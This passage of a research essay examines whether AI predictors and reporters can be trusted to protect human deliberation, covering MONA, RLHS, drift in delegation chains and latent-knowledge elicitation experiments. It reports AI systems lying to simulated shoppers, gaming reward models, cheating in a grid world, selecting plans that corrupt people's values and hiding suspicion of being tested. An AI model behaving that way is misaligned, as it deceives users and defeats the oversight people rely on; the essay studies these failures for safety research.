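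The approval must also be good enough to learn from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the data released with the original experiments, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while an agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These were also short training runs, mostly one per setting.

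### When foresight misleads

An AI can also exploit foresight by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When the shoppers rated the advice straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their choices fell. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When the shoppers instead rated the advice after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase, the true value of their choices rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the products had 8K resolution.

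This is good evidence that hindsight helps when people lack facts. But the simulated shoppers wanted the same things before and after the purchase. If living with an outcome changes what people want, as the town's campaign did, their later rating may be less reliable than their first one.

Foresight evaluation with an honest reporter can avoid both problems. Today's judges see the predicted outcome and can ask about it, so they would learn that the screen isn't 8K without having bought it first. This works only if they understand the outcome well enough to ask the right questions.

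### A predictor with no stake in the result

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the newest proposal, tries to remove the incentive from the predictor itself. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data. They would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world, or use those effects to choose between versions of it. Training would therefore give it no direct reason to distort a forecast to bring about some result.

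An earlier idea was to build a predictor that ignores its own influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses this as "consequence-blindness" but calls the concept nebulous, because a prediction can affect its own chances of coming true in many ways. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training doesn't reward those effects.

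Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. How small they are in a real system is still unknown.

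The result covers only the predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse or agents that people build on top of it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The delegation scheme adds a search for the plan with the best predicted verdict. A disinterested predictor would accurately forecast that the campaign's residents will give it a 9, so the search would choose the campaign if people scored plans in hindsight. People would therefore still need decoupled evaluation.

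Bengio and colleagues also propose a guardrail that withholds an answer or blocks an action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. To protect the deliberators' judgement this way, developers would have to specify what counts as harming it, but there is no agreed definition of manipulation.

### Judges from another world

Outside judges may undervalue a good future because it isn't theirs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world being judged. For example, someone from 1800 who saw a modern city might be more struck by the empty churches than by the absence of smallpox.

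Honest answers can correct a judge's factual mistakes, such as a belief that the people in the city are starving, but they can't give the judge the experience of living there. Residents usually know things about a place that visitors miss, and decoupled evaluation gives up some of that knowledge to avoid rewarding manipulation. People could accept facts from the residents but not ratings. This works for "How many children died last year?" but not for "Is this a good life?", because the answer is itself a rating.

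### Reflecting apart

In his exchange with Dai, Christiano mentioned three fallback options for people who can't tell helpful friends from manipulative ones. They could separate and reflect on their own until they are wise enough to decide who is safe to talk to, perhaps by looking at each other's histories. They could talk only to people they trust. Or they could commit early to not using powerful AI advisers, though he warned that the time for such commitments "rapidly approaches and passes".

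These options have drawbacks too. A woman who reflects alone is safe from manipulative friends but has nobody to point out her mistakes. A trusted circle protects her only if no member has already come under an AI's influence. Giving up AI advisers works best if everyone does it, because groups that keep theirs may gain wealth and influence that the others lose.

Answers to narrow questions could help people keep such rules. "Has anyone in the group used an AI adviser this year?" is much clearer than "Has anyone manipulated the group?" But if an adviser changed someone's values before she made the commitment, she could keep it perfectly and every answer would still be reassuring.

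## If each day is certified safe, is the whole deliberation safe?

The remedies so far protect one judgement at a time, but a long deliberation involves thousands of them. Even if every handover looks safe to the person making it, the last delegate may be someone the first would not have trusted.

In the forum discussion, Christiano explained why he would still judge short steps. If he watched a person living in 2030, he might not be able to tell whether things were going well for them. He would leave that judgement to a person in 2029, after someone in 2028 had helped him establish that 2029 was going well. The person in 2029 knows that year's technology, slang and quarrels, most of which will still be around a year later, so honest answers about 2030 will tell her more than they would tell us.

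Shorter steps make each judgement easier, but people have to make more judgements. Suppose a corruption slips past a yearly check in 4% of years and past a daily check on one day in 10,000. The daily figure is 400 times lower, but people run the daily check 365 times a year, so the yearly risk falls only from 4% to 3.6%. Shorter steps greatly reduce the total risk only if the error rate per check falls much faster than the step length. They may even do harm in the case of the slow virus, because it changes so little in a day that a yearly check is more likely to detect it.

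### Errors that happen by chance

With a daily chance of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one unnoticed corruption in 30 years (10,957 days) is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁹⁵⁷ ≈ 67%.

The risk passes 50% after 19 years. To keep it below 1% for all 30 years, the daily chance would have to be less than one in a million.

One corruption need not ruin the whole deliberation if later delegates can recover from it. The forum post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Such simulations would create and check one that can do six months of work, which would help create one that can do twelve, and so on up to decades. In the argument that followed, the post's author was asked whether errors would compound. The author replied that they might if nobody looked for them, but compared the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls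 back to the middle after a small push. A varied group of simulations would tend to fail in different ways, so its members could notice and repair each other's faults.

Recovery makes a large difference. If corrupted delegates have a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of returning to sound judgement, the chance that the deliberation is corrupted on any particular day never rises above about 9%, however long it lasts.

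Mistakes about facts often do get corrected in this way, because people keep encountering evidence against them. A change in values may not be, because a delegate who has come to love paperclips sees nothing to repair, and she chooses the next delegate. Another reader of the post objected that combining safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole. The chain of delegates is a good example, since each handover can be safe by the standards of the person making it while those standards get worse.

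### Drift

Suppose people could measure a delegate's values on a scale and approve any successor whose values differ from the delegate's by less than 1 point. If each successor's values move half a point in the same direction, every successor is approved, and after 100 successors the values have moved 50 points.

The direction of the steps matters more than their size. If each half-point change were equally likely to go either way, most would cancel out, and the typical distance after 100 steps would be only 5 points (0.5 × √100). The effects of ordinary moods and chance conversations may largely cancel out like this, but the effects of a steady pressure, such as a habit of relying on one adviser, do not.

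Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates drift with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he will still be a pacifist and can give the money to charity. Each version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming up to 5% more murderous than he already is, so the original would happily stop after five pills. But those five pills change him, and he is then willing to take five more, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

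Nobody deceives Gandhi at any point. Honest answers would tell him exactly what each pill does, and he would take it anyway.

A chain can also go wrong when each step looks like moral improvement. Stuart Armstrong (2013) described such a chain as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to follow what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. His imaginary self first becomes more altruistic towards humans, then towards animals. Since the boundaries of sentience and life are unclear, he comes to value all living things and then everything that exists. The seventh version of him notices that animals kill each other and damage valuable rocks, and decides to destroy all life. A reader imagined showing this sequence to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step it should have forbidden, and by what general rule,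 and the person can't answer.

### When a planner chooses the steps

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that corruption happens by accident, but an AI that searches for high-scoring plans can make a very rare accident happen regularly.

Suppose the AI compares 1,000 plans for each day, and 1 plan in 10,000 would corrupt a delegate without anyone noticing. On about one day in ten, the thousand will include at least one such plan. If these plans score highest because they make the delegates easier to please, the AI will choose one whenever it finds one. The chance of an unnoticed corruption then reaches 95% within 30 days. If the AI picked each day's plan at random, reaching 95% would take about 80 years.

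Selection also speeds up drift. If the plans push the delegate's values in random directions, usually by about half a point, the AI can nearly always find one that moves them just under a full point in the direction that benefits it. After 100 approved days, the values will have moved almost 100 points.

If decoupled evaluation works, it would bring the error rate back to roughly what chance would produce. But other people and other AIs could still be searching for ways past the same check, as the paperclip marketer was, and a method that works one day will probably work the next.

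### Comparing each delegate with the first

The obvious repair is to compare each delegate with H₀ as well as with the previous day's delegate. If H₀ allows a total change of 10 points, a drift of half a point a day reaches the limit after 20 days. Armstrong wanted this kind of safeguard and said his initial values should dominate in any large conflict.

One of his readers pointed out that a deeply racist person who could veto any future self he now finds objectionable would stay racist, however much he learned. Another imagined a white man in the 18th century who refuses to give Black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man has correctly predicted where the reasoning leads, and the rule entitles him to stop it. Measuring how far he would move from his starting point can't help him, because giving up his prejudices and giving up his compassion may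 both move him 50 points.

The scheme uses short steps because H₀ can't judge long ones, so asking H₀ to look at the distant delegate and decide whether the change was good would bring back the original difficulty. Christiano did not trust himself to make that judgement about a person in 2030.

H₀ could make a less drastic repair by setting a few fixed limits and leaving everything else open. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Limits on actions are easier to check with narrow answers than limits on values, since "Did the delegates have anyone killed?" is much clearer than "Do they still respect life?" Limits on actions would have stopped both Gandhi and the seventh Armstrong. However, a fixed limit could also preserve a moral mistake, since an 18th-century slaveholder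 might have set one to protect the right to own slaves.

One of Armstrong's readers proposed that the first and last selves argue, and that the last self's values count only if it convinces the first. This would let the racist change his mind for good reasons, but another reader asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as convincing him. A third suggested allowing only two or three steps at first and letting the self at the end of them decide whether to change the limit. That would limit the damage from early drift, but the self deciding whether to allow more steps would already have changed, like the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill.

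### Is there a difference between drift and progress?

Most of these repairs use H₀'s present values to judge the change. Distinguishing drift from progress without relying on those values requires another standard, and it isn't clear that one exists. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection. He denies that a process of reflection is ideal just because the person who comes out of it approves of it. "Self-ratification is too cheap", he writes, because someone who can brainwash a person into loving paperclips can probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

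One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist knows that it would convert her too, and that she would then be glad she had read it. She could regard the book as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life, and knowing its effect on her doesn't settle which is right.

A daily chain requires approval in advance as well as afterwards, because each delegate must accept the next one. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended this approach, arguing that people can take "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". But the reader expected it to lose its value quickly once people had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction, and faced hard questions about which kinds of reflection are best. The case for short steps is therefore strongest at the start of the deliberation,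 when the delegates still share most of H₀'s concerns.

Adding more checks does not remove the difficulty. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking for a thousand years themselves. He can always ask why there are not a hundred copies, or why nobody checks the second ten.

Carlsmith also considers the hope that different paths of reflection converge. If people could start many chains from H₀, vary the books, friends and order of events, and find that all the chains ended with similar values, the result would at least not be an accident of one path. But many paths can lead into the same trap. He imagines machines so blissful that people who spend time in them regularly come to see this as the highest good. If the people in every chain eventually tried the machines, they might all end up with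 that view.

If the chains end in different places, people may have no factual basis for calling one of them drift. Carlsmith thinks limited agreement could still be useful. For example, hardly any plausible future version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so a chain that ended there would be suspect. Such agreement could expose the seventh Armstrong, but probably not a delegate who cares slightly less about distant people. The forum post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more hopeful about where even a dictator's reflection would lead, but its author admits having no confident model of when such reflection turns out well.

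### The comparison with life without AI

Christiano and colleagues reply that people without AI run the same risk, since they too hope to reach good conclusions through a long series of everyday choices. Under the scheme, an AI also asks what kind of tomorrow they want and helps bring it about. People can still grow as slowly and carefully as they would have without AI, and their later selves can build new tools or hand the decision to a machine if they think that wise.

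This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee, because there is none in ordinary life either. Over generations, people have drifted far from their ancestors' values without anyone's approval. An AI that prevented wars and famines could remove some of the worst influences on human judgement, so the chain might be safer than history has been.

The comparison is weakest where the AI selects what happens to people. Advertisers and politicians already test messages on the public, but nobody has been able to compare a thousand versions of a woman's next day and arrange the one that will make her easiest to satisfy. People without AI also make different mistakes and can learn from each other's. If one AI advises everybody, they may all make the same mistakes at once and lose the variety that helps groups recover.

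The consequences also differ. Someone who reaches a foolish conclusion after thirty years of ordinary life can usually do only limited damage, but the late delegates' verdicts direct a powerful AI. The AI has to predict those verdicts before it acts, so an error late in the imagined chain can affect what it does today.

Wei Dai pointed out that prediction adds another risk, because the chain of delegates might reach futures that the AI considers very unlikely and has had no reason to learn to predict. If each delegate chose a successor from a future that had a 50% chance of following their own, the tenth would live in a future with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Christiano answered that he wants delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist. He worried that very alien people might behave strangely and be hard for the AI to reason about. The prediction problem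 doesn't arise when people actually live through each day, because they can see what they have become.

### Delegates who keep quiet

A later, wiser delegate may be the first to realise that an early step went wrong, and the scheme needs her to say so. Suppose a woman discovers in year 20 that the AI made a bad decision in year 3 and lost most of the resources it was supposed to gather for her town. If the AI can predict her complaint before year 3, it can choose a different plan. But then she never becomes the person she is in year 20, and the daughter she had in year 8 is never born.

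Christiano raised this problem himself in his exchange with Dai and said it was not clear how to handle it. The woman may care more about her daughter than about the lost resources, and so claim to be content. She exists only in the AI's predictions, but if those predictions are accurate, they will include her not speaking up.

Ideally, he would ask each delegate only what she wants to happen next. She would not have to evaluate her whole situation. She also would not know that the AI might "back up" and try another future if it could not give her what she wanted, so she would have no reason to hide anything. But delegates are supposed to become wiser, and a wise delegate who knows how the scheme works could guess that a complaint might make the AI back up.

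Christiano thinks any approach has trouble with people who regret their own early deliberation. A danger more distinctive to his scheme is that people overlook the AI's early failures because they want to protect the lives they have. They might even look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then lose its incentive to gather resources, since no delegate would mark it down for failing to do so. Christiano saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the decoupling that removes the incentive to manipulate. He expects similar trouble, often worse, in other schemes, for instance if outside judges rate their own world far above the alternatives.

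Silence from the delegates is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose an early step is equally likely to have been sound or corrupted, and later delegates would discover a corruption 60% of the time. If they always reported what they discovered, silence would raise the odds that the step was sound from even to 2.5 to 1. If they reported only a third of the corruptions they discovered, the odds would rise to just 1.25 to 1.

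An honest reporter could partly make up for this, because it does not depend on what the woman is willing to say. "Does she believe that the AI failed in year 3?" is a fairly clear question, and the predictor may well represent the answer. But if the AI acts on that answer, it overrules the person the earlier delegates chose to make the judgement. And if she suspects the AI can detect her regrets, she has a good reason to avoid finding out what happened in year 3.

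## Can present AI systems give such answers reliably?

The delegation scheme needs a reporter that answers honestly even when nobody can check its answers. Developers can reward a model for right answers to questions they can grade, and today's models answer many such questions well. But people in the scheme would also ask about things they can't see, such as whether a delegate's footage is genuine. A model's record on graded questions doesn't show that it will answer these honestly.

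### Two ways to earn the same score

As in the SmartVault, an honest reporter and a human simulator can get the same training score. Friedl and colleagues give an example in which an engineer labels many short programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. A model trained on these labels might learn to judge whether a program is correct, or to predict whether the engineer would call it correct. The two approaches give different answers only when a program contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

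More labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of model, because both give the same answers about every program the engineer can judge. Hiring a team of engineers who find subtler faults would rule out a model that imitates one engineer, but not a model that imitates the team.

If the engineer always overlooks one kind of fault, and this makes 1% of the labels wrong, a model whose answers are all true scores 99%, while one that predicts the engineer's labels can score 100%.

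Labels about people's judgement would probably contain many such mistakes. Developers might train a reporter to recognise when an outside influence has shifted someone's opinion by asking the people concerned. But most people who used a slanted writing assistant denied that it had influenced them, especially if they disagreed with it, so a reporter trained on their answers could learn to predict the denials. Developers could get better labels from short experiments in which they control the influence.

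### A proof about feedback

Friedl and colleagues express this problem mathematically using the causal influence diagrams described earlier. They separate the variables that developers can observe from latent ones, which developers can't. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check an answer about temperature against the report. They have no measurements of sunshine, so the diagram can't contain an arrow from sunshine to the model's reward, although the model may be able to infer it from the other readings.

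On one definition, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the value the model considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal makes an honest decision that isn't truthful.

The paper's first result is encouraging. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information to settle a question will always guess right, so its honest answers will be true. Developers can then reward honesty by rewarding true answers, provided they know which answers are true.

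Other results show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that evaluator's feedback is dishonest, because it gives the answers the evaluator would accept. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the model can't predict them. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the model may still imitate the evaluator, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes outside training and the training method does not favour one capable model over another.

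This last result doesn't imply that dishonesty is likely. Ordinary training might happen to favour honest models, but developers couldn't confirm this from answers they can grade, because honest and dishonest models give the same ones. The proof doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training.

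Their setting is easier than the delegation scheme in several ways. They assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes cases like the copied woman, whose friends have no concept for what has changed in her. Their questions ask for the value of a variable, such as where the diamond is. The proof does not cover questions about causes, such as "Why does this woman look the same as yesterday?", which Christiano and colleagues rely on. The first two results also assume that the model's answers affect only its reward, whereas people in the scheme would use the answers to choose plans.

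Their definition of honesty also allows a model to answer "yes" when asked whether a delegate's judgement is sound, even if it considers this only 51% likely. Those odds are about 1 to 1, far worse than the 9 to 1 that people in the earlier examples assumed before asking anything. To certify the deliberators, people would need the model's probability as well as its best guess, and training would have to make the model report that probability honestly too.

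### Drawing out a secret word

Researchers need cases in which they know what a model is hiding to test whether a method can recover hidden knowledge. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, in which the measurements can look good even when the real outcome is bad, as when a thief fools the vault's camera. That year, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the question, then looked for the right answers in the models' internal activity. Later experiments have used models that withhold information.

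Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play a game like Taboo. Each version gave hints about one secret word and never said it, even if the user guessed correctly. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

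The researchers then tried to work out what the words were. Some methods used only what the model wrote, while others used its internal activity, which passes through a series of layers before the model produces a word. A technique called the logit lens shows which words the model would favour if the computation stopped at an earlier layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

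| Method | Models whose secret word it found in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Asking with prompts that another AI designed to extract the word | 17.5% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is", before the game | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% |
| Letting a second model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
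| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The most successful method used only the model's outputs. It worked because good hints reveal the word, and Cywiński and colleagues don't expect it to work on a model that is actively concealing an objective. The logit lens and the autoencoder did better than asking directly, but the researchers read layer 32 because they had found that the secret words often appeared there. To choose a layer in an unfamiliar model, they would first need to test layers on other secrets they already knew.

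The five guesses are also less useful for questions about deliberators. A list of five words that contains the right one is valuable because someone can check each word. But "Did anyone threaten her?" has only two possible answers, so a list containing both provides no information.

### Censored facts and confessions

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that withhold or misstate facts because their developers censored them, which is a less artificial test than hiding a secret word. In an ordinary chat, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 43 out of 100 for honesty, and 37% of its replies contained lies. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored 94. When the researchers instead used Qwen to continue a text, its score rose to 63 and the share of replies with lies fell to 17%. A smaller Qwen model's honesty score rose from 17 to 35. A simple change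 of format therefore brought out some knowledge that the models hadn't reported in chat, but it didn't eliminate the lies.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a model to have a second, "honest" persona that can comment on what the model has done. The researchers tried this on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit invented weaknesses in the systems that score AI answers. The persona detected this behaviour with 96% accuracy. Even in an empty conversation, it often admitted to the behaviour and listed specific tricks, although nobody had trained it to do so. According to the paper, some of the accuracy may come from shortcuts, because another model generated the training data.

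Accuracy on a fixed test overstates how well such a reporter would protect the deliberators, because a search for high-scoring plans may favour the few corrupting plans that the reporter misses.

People also need to know whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses its internal activity to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. On questions whose answers the models lacked, it was 0.28 to 0.40. Recognition stayed high when a model withheld an answer it had, but fell when the researchers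 had removed the knowledge.

This method could help with the predictor that never works out whether an adviser has manipulated a delegate. If the method found no sign of recognition, people would have some reason to treat the predictor's answer as a guess. But they have to put the correct answer on the list first, which they can do for "Who visited her on Tuesday?" but not for an influence that nobody has a concept for.

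### Three realistic difficulties

Researchers in these experiments knew the secrets, so they could tell which methods worked. For a real question that nobody can answer, they would need a method that works without the correct answer. They could train a probe, a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity, on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. They could also train a probe without any known answers, for example by looking for a pattern that gives opposite scores to "this claim is true" and "this claim is false", since a model that encodes the answer should represent the two differently.

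*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods with Meta's Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters). The methods can do well on school mathematics under ideal conditions. The researchers made the conditions more realistic in three ways.

They first added prominent features unrelated to the truth, so that solutions to the mathematics problems differed in punctuation, tense or whether they flattered the user. The most prominent of these features made the methods less accurate. On statements about politics, most methods detected a statement's political leaning instead of whether it was true, even though the prompt was clearly about truth.

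The next experiment tested the effect of making failures rare. Methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Methods that used no labels did badly even when half the examples were malicious, partly because they picked up irrelevant features such as length. They often did worse when malicious examples were rare or absent.

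Finally, the researchers mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method should have assigned high confidence to the mathematics answers and low confidence to the political ones. Many methods assigned at least as much confidence to the political answers, and one labelled every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the results by combining several probes, or by combining easy labelled questions with methods that need no labels. Both ideas helped in some tests, but no technique did reliably well on all three difficulties.

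A reporter for the deliberators would face several problems at once. A model's internal activity may represent whether a delegate sounds cheerful, or agrees with the person asking, much more prominently than whether her judgement is her own. Developers have no confirmed examples of an AI corrupting a person's values over decades. Many influences are also borderline cases of manipulation, so a reporter that gives a confident answer about all of them would mislead people waiting for a clear yes.

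Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the study's datasets are artificial and that it did not cover every method. The Llama models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may represent truth more clearly. On the other hand, the study did not include models that deliberately interfere with the methods. The researchers also warn that failures may go unnoticed in real use, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers to compare them with.

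*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to use a model's latent concept of a better evaluator. Developers would train the model under evaluators of varying quality, so that it learns how the right response depends on that quality. In deployment, they would ask for the response that suits an ideal evaluator. The model would then have to extrapolate beyond its training data, and it might report either the truth or what an exceptionally careful human would believe. If both fit the training data equally well, the impossibility result still applies.

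### Translating internal activity into text

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they don't have to rely on what the model reports. *LatentQA* trains a decoder, itself a language model, to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal activity, using samples of that activity paired with questions and answers. This training requires researchers to have some idea of the right answers, so for harder questions they again have to hope that it carries over.

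Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such answers. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy receives h, a list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one point, and writes a text z about it. The other copy sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training then reduces the average error

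‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers. After training, the texts preserved enough information to account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

The explanations can reveal things the model doesn't write. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original language.

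In another test, the explanation suggested that Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, turned it back into numbers and fed the difference into the model. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts, which is evidence that the explanation had described something the model used.

The method also revealed cases in which Claude seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't write this down. Nobody can check such a finding directly, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs. The researchers instead made the test look more realistic and found that the signs of suspicion became rarer. Researchers could validate questions about deliberators in a similar way, by varying a known influence and checking whether the explanations change with it.

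However, training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction, even if they are false. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can directly check an explanation's accuracy, because nobody knows what the activity encodes. Explanations sometimes contain invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, an explanation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the invented details usually fit the passage's theme, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur across neighbouring words.

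This weakness is a problem for the delegation scheme because narrow questions are about details. An explanation might correctly suggest that someone is pressuring a delegate but be wrong about who, when or how. It would still be a useful warning, though not a reliable answer to "Did the AI threaten her on Tuesday?"

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025)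 describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that rely only on what a model writes may therefore miss more as models improve.

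The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including one during cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly where to look, but H₀ would have to decide whether to trust a plan before it is carried out, without knowing whether anything is wrong with it.

### From hidden facts to influence on people

In most of these experiments, the hidden fact was something in a model or a text, such as a secret word, a censored event or an error in a calculation. None involved asking a model whether it had changed the person it was talking to. A model that can be made to reveal a word it has learned might still have no reliable information about how it has affected a user.

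The experiment by Shen and colleagues on hidden aims comes closer to this question, because GPT-4o both talked with the participants and predicted how far their beliefs had moved. But it measured how accurate such predictions were, not whether the models' reports were honest.

Asking a model about its habits may not reveal much about them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with their behaviour and finds that a model's description fits other models about as well as it fits the model itself. The descriptions were stable, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so asking again would usually produce the same answer. The study did not cover influence on users, but it gives people a reason to doubt a model that consistently denies manipulating them.

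*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an AI assistant that would answer questions about another model by drawing on a large collection of experiments. One intended question is whether the model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity. This would be useful to ask about the chatbots that learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in vulnerable users. The assistant does not exist yet, and a correct answer would describe the model's behaviour but not its effects on people.

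Researchers could test honesty about influence more directly by extending the experiments on writing assistants. They could randomly assign people a slanted or neutral assistant, record their opinions before and after, and then question the model that helped them. They could check its answer to "Did you suggest more arguments for one side?" against the record of each conversation. However, they could not check its answer to "Would she hold this opinion if she had written alone?" for any one participant, because the control group reveals only the average effect.
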